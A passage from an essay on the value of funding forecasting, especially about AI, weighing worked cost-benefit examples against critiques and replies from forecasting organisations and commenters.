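Different guesses would change the ranking. If preparations take a long time, monitoring may have only a 10% chance of being in time, and its value falls to $0.36 per dollar spent.

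The foundation may do best by asking its own staff whether they would act on the forecast before it commissions anything. Suppose that interviews costing $20,000 would reveal the answer, and that there is a 70% chance the staff wouldn't act on the forecast. If they wouldn't, the foundation could cancel the project and save $200,000. If they would, the project is worth $840,000. The average net gain is 0.3 × ($840,000 − $200,000) − $20,000 = $172,000, compared with $52,000 if the foundation funds the project without asking.

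These figures cover one foundation. If the same forecast guided $1 billion of spending with the same chances at each step, the project would be worth $2.5 million. A project could therefore be worth funding for its many users combined, even if none of them should pay for it alone. But if the forecast also made companies race, the foundation would have to subtract that harm, which could be larger than all the savings.

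### Whether to fund forecasting at all

Some skilled forecasters think charities have already spent too much on forecasting. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a writer who was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold estimates that donors connected with effective altruism have spent close to $100 million on it. Most of that money paid for platforms and tools rather than forecasts that somebody needed.

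The writer points out that other charities can show results, such as about 200,000 lives saved by preventing malaria, while hardly anyone can name a forecast that demonstrably improved an important decision. Donors who back risky projects in the hope of a few great successes should stop if those successes don't come. The writer suspects that forecasting still gets funded partly because it is fun, and because correcting a prediction market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world.

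The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and that it has advised senior American national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In the best public example, forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on those benchmarks. The chief executive says this helped persuade the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to offer money for better benchmarks.

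The chief executive also conceded that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress and that the institute has not yet identified which experts people should trust. But AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. The institute compares its work with that of think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure.

Another commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* objected that showing a forecast informed a policy does not show that the policy improved, and that forecasting about AI has to compete with everything else AI safety funders could support. The chief executive agreed that outsiders are right to want evidence, and said the institute had shared confidential case studies with its funders. Those case studies may be enough for the funders who received them, but they give others little reason to contribute.

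The $100 million would have been well spent if forecasts had saved 12% of about $830 million in other spending, or 1.3% of $7.7 billion. Savings of that size are possible, because governments and charities spend billions on AI policy. The institute measures its influence partly by citations in newspapers and official reports, but a citation doesn't show that any of that money was redirected.

Several replies accept part of the criticism but want to spend the money differently. A grant-maker at Founders Pledge, also a superforecaster, doubts that more precision is worth funding, because no important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%. The grant-maker thinks the main benefit comes from the work behind a forecast, such as finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. Someone from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, thinks too much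 money went to platforms and research and almost none to helping officials use forecasts. Spending more on that help would suit the Swift Centre's business, but it also fits the calculation above, where helping people use a forecast added as much value as the forecast itself.

A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* had already complained that Metaculus and INFER, another funded platform, had underwhelming visible effects per dollar. The commenter allowed that the platforms might have influenced decisions in private, but doubted it.

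Small projects are easier to justify. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an organiser of yearly surveys about AI progress reports spending 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, and guesses that other people spent 20 to 60. The organiser finds the surveys' impact unclear and calls running another one a borderline decision. At $100 an hour, the preparation cost less than $8,000, so a one in 1,500 chance of a $12 million benefit would cover it. But hundreds of people also took part, and if 400 of them spent an hour each, the total cost was about six times as high.

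In the same discussion, Lifland says he prefers work like *AI 2027* to collecting many people's quick estimates, because he thinks such work is useful more for the new ways of thinking it offers than for its particular numbers. The post's writer expects that scenario to look badly wrong and to make people less likely to believe safety researchers' later warnings. Lifland shares the worry but is very unsure how serious the damage would be.

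In 2022, a commenter on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* argued that information about AI risk was very valuable to the Future Fund, because a high enough estimate might lead the fund to work almost entirely on AI. This is a better argument than the general claim that forecasts improve decisions, because the commenter named a decision and a result that could change it. Funders could ask every applicant to name both, and the date by which the result is needed.
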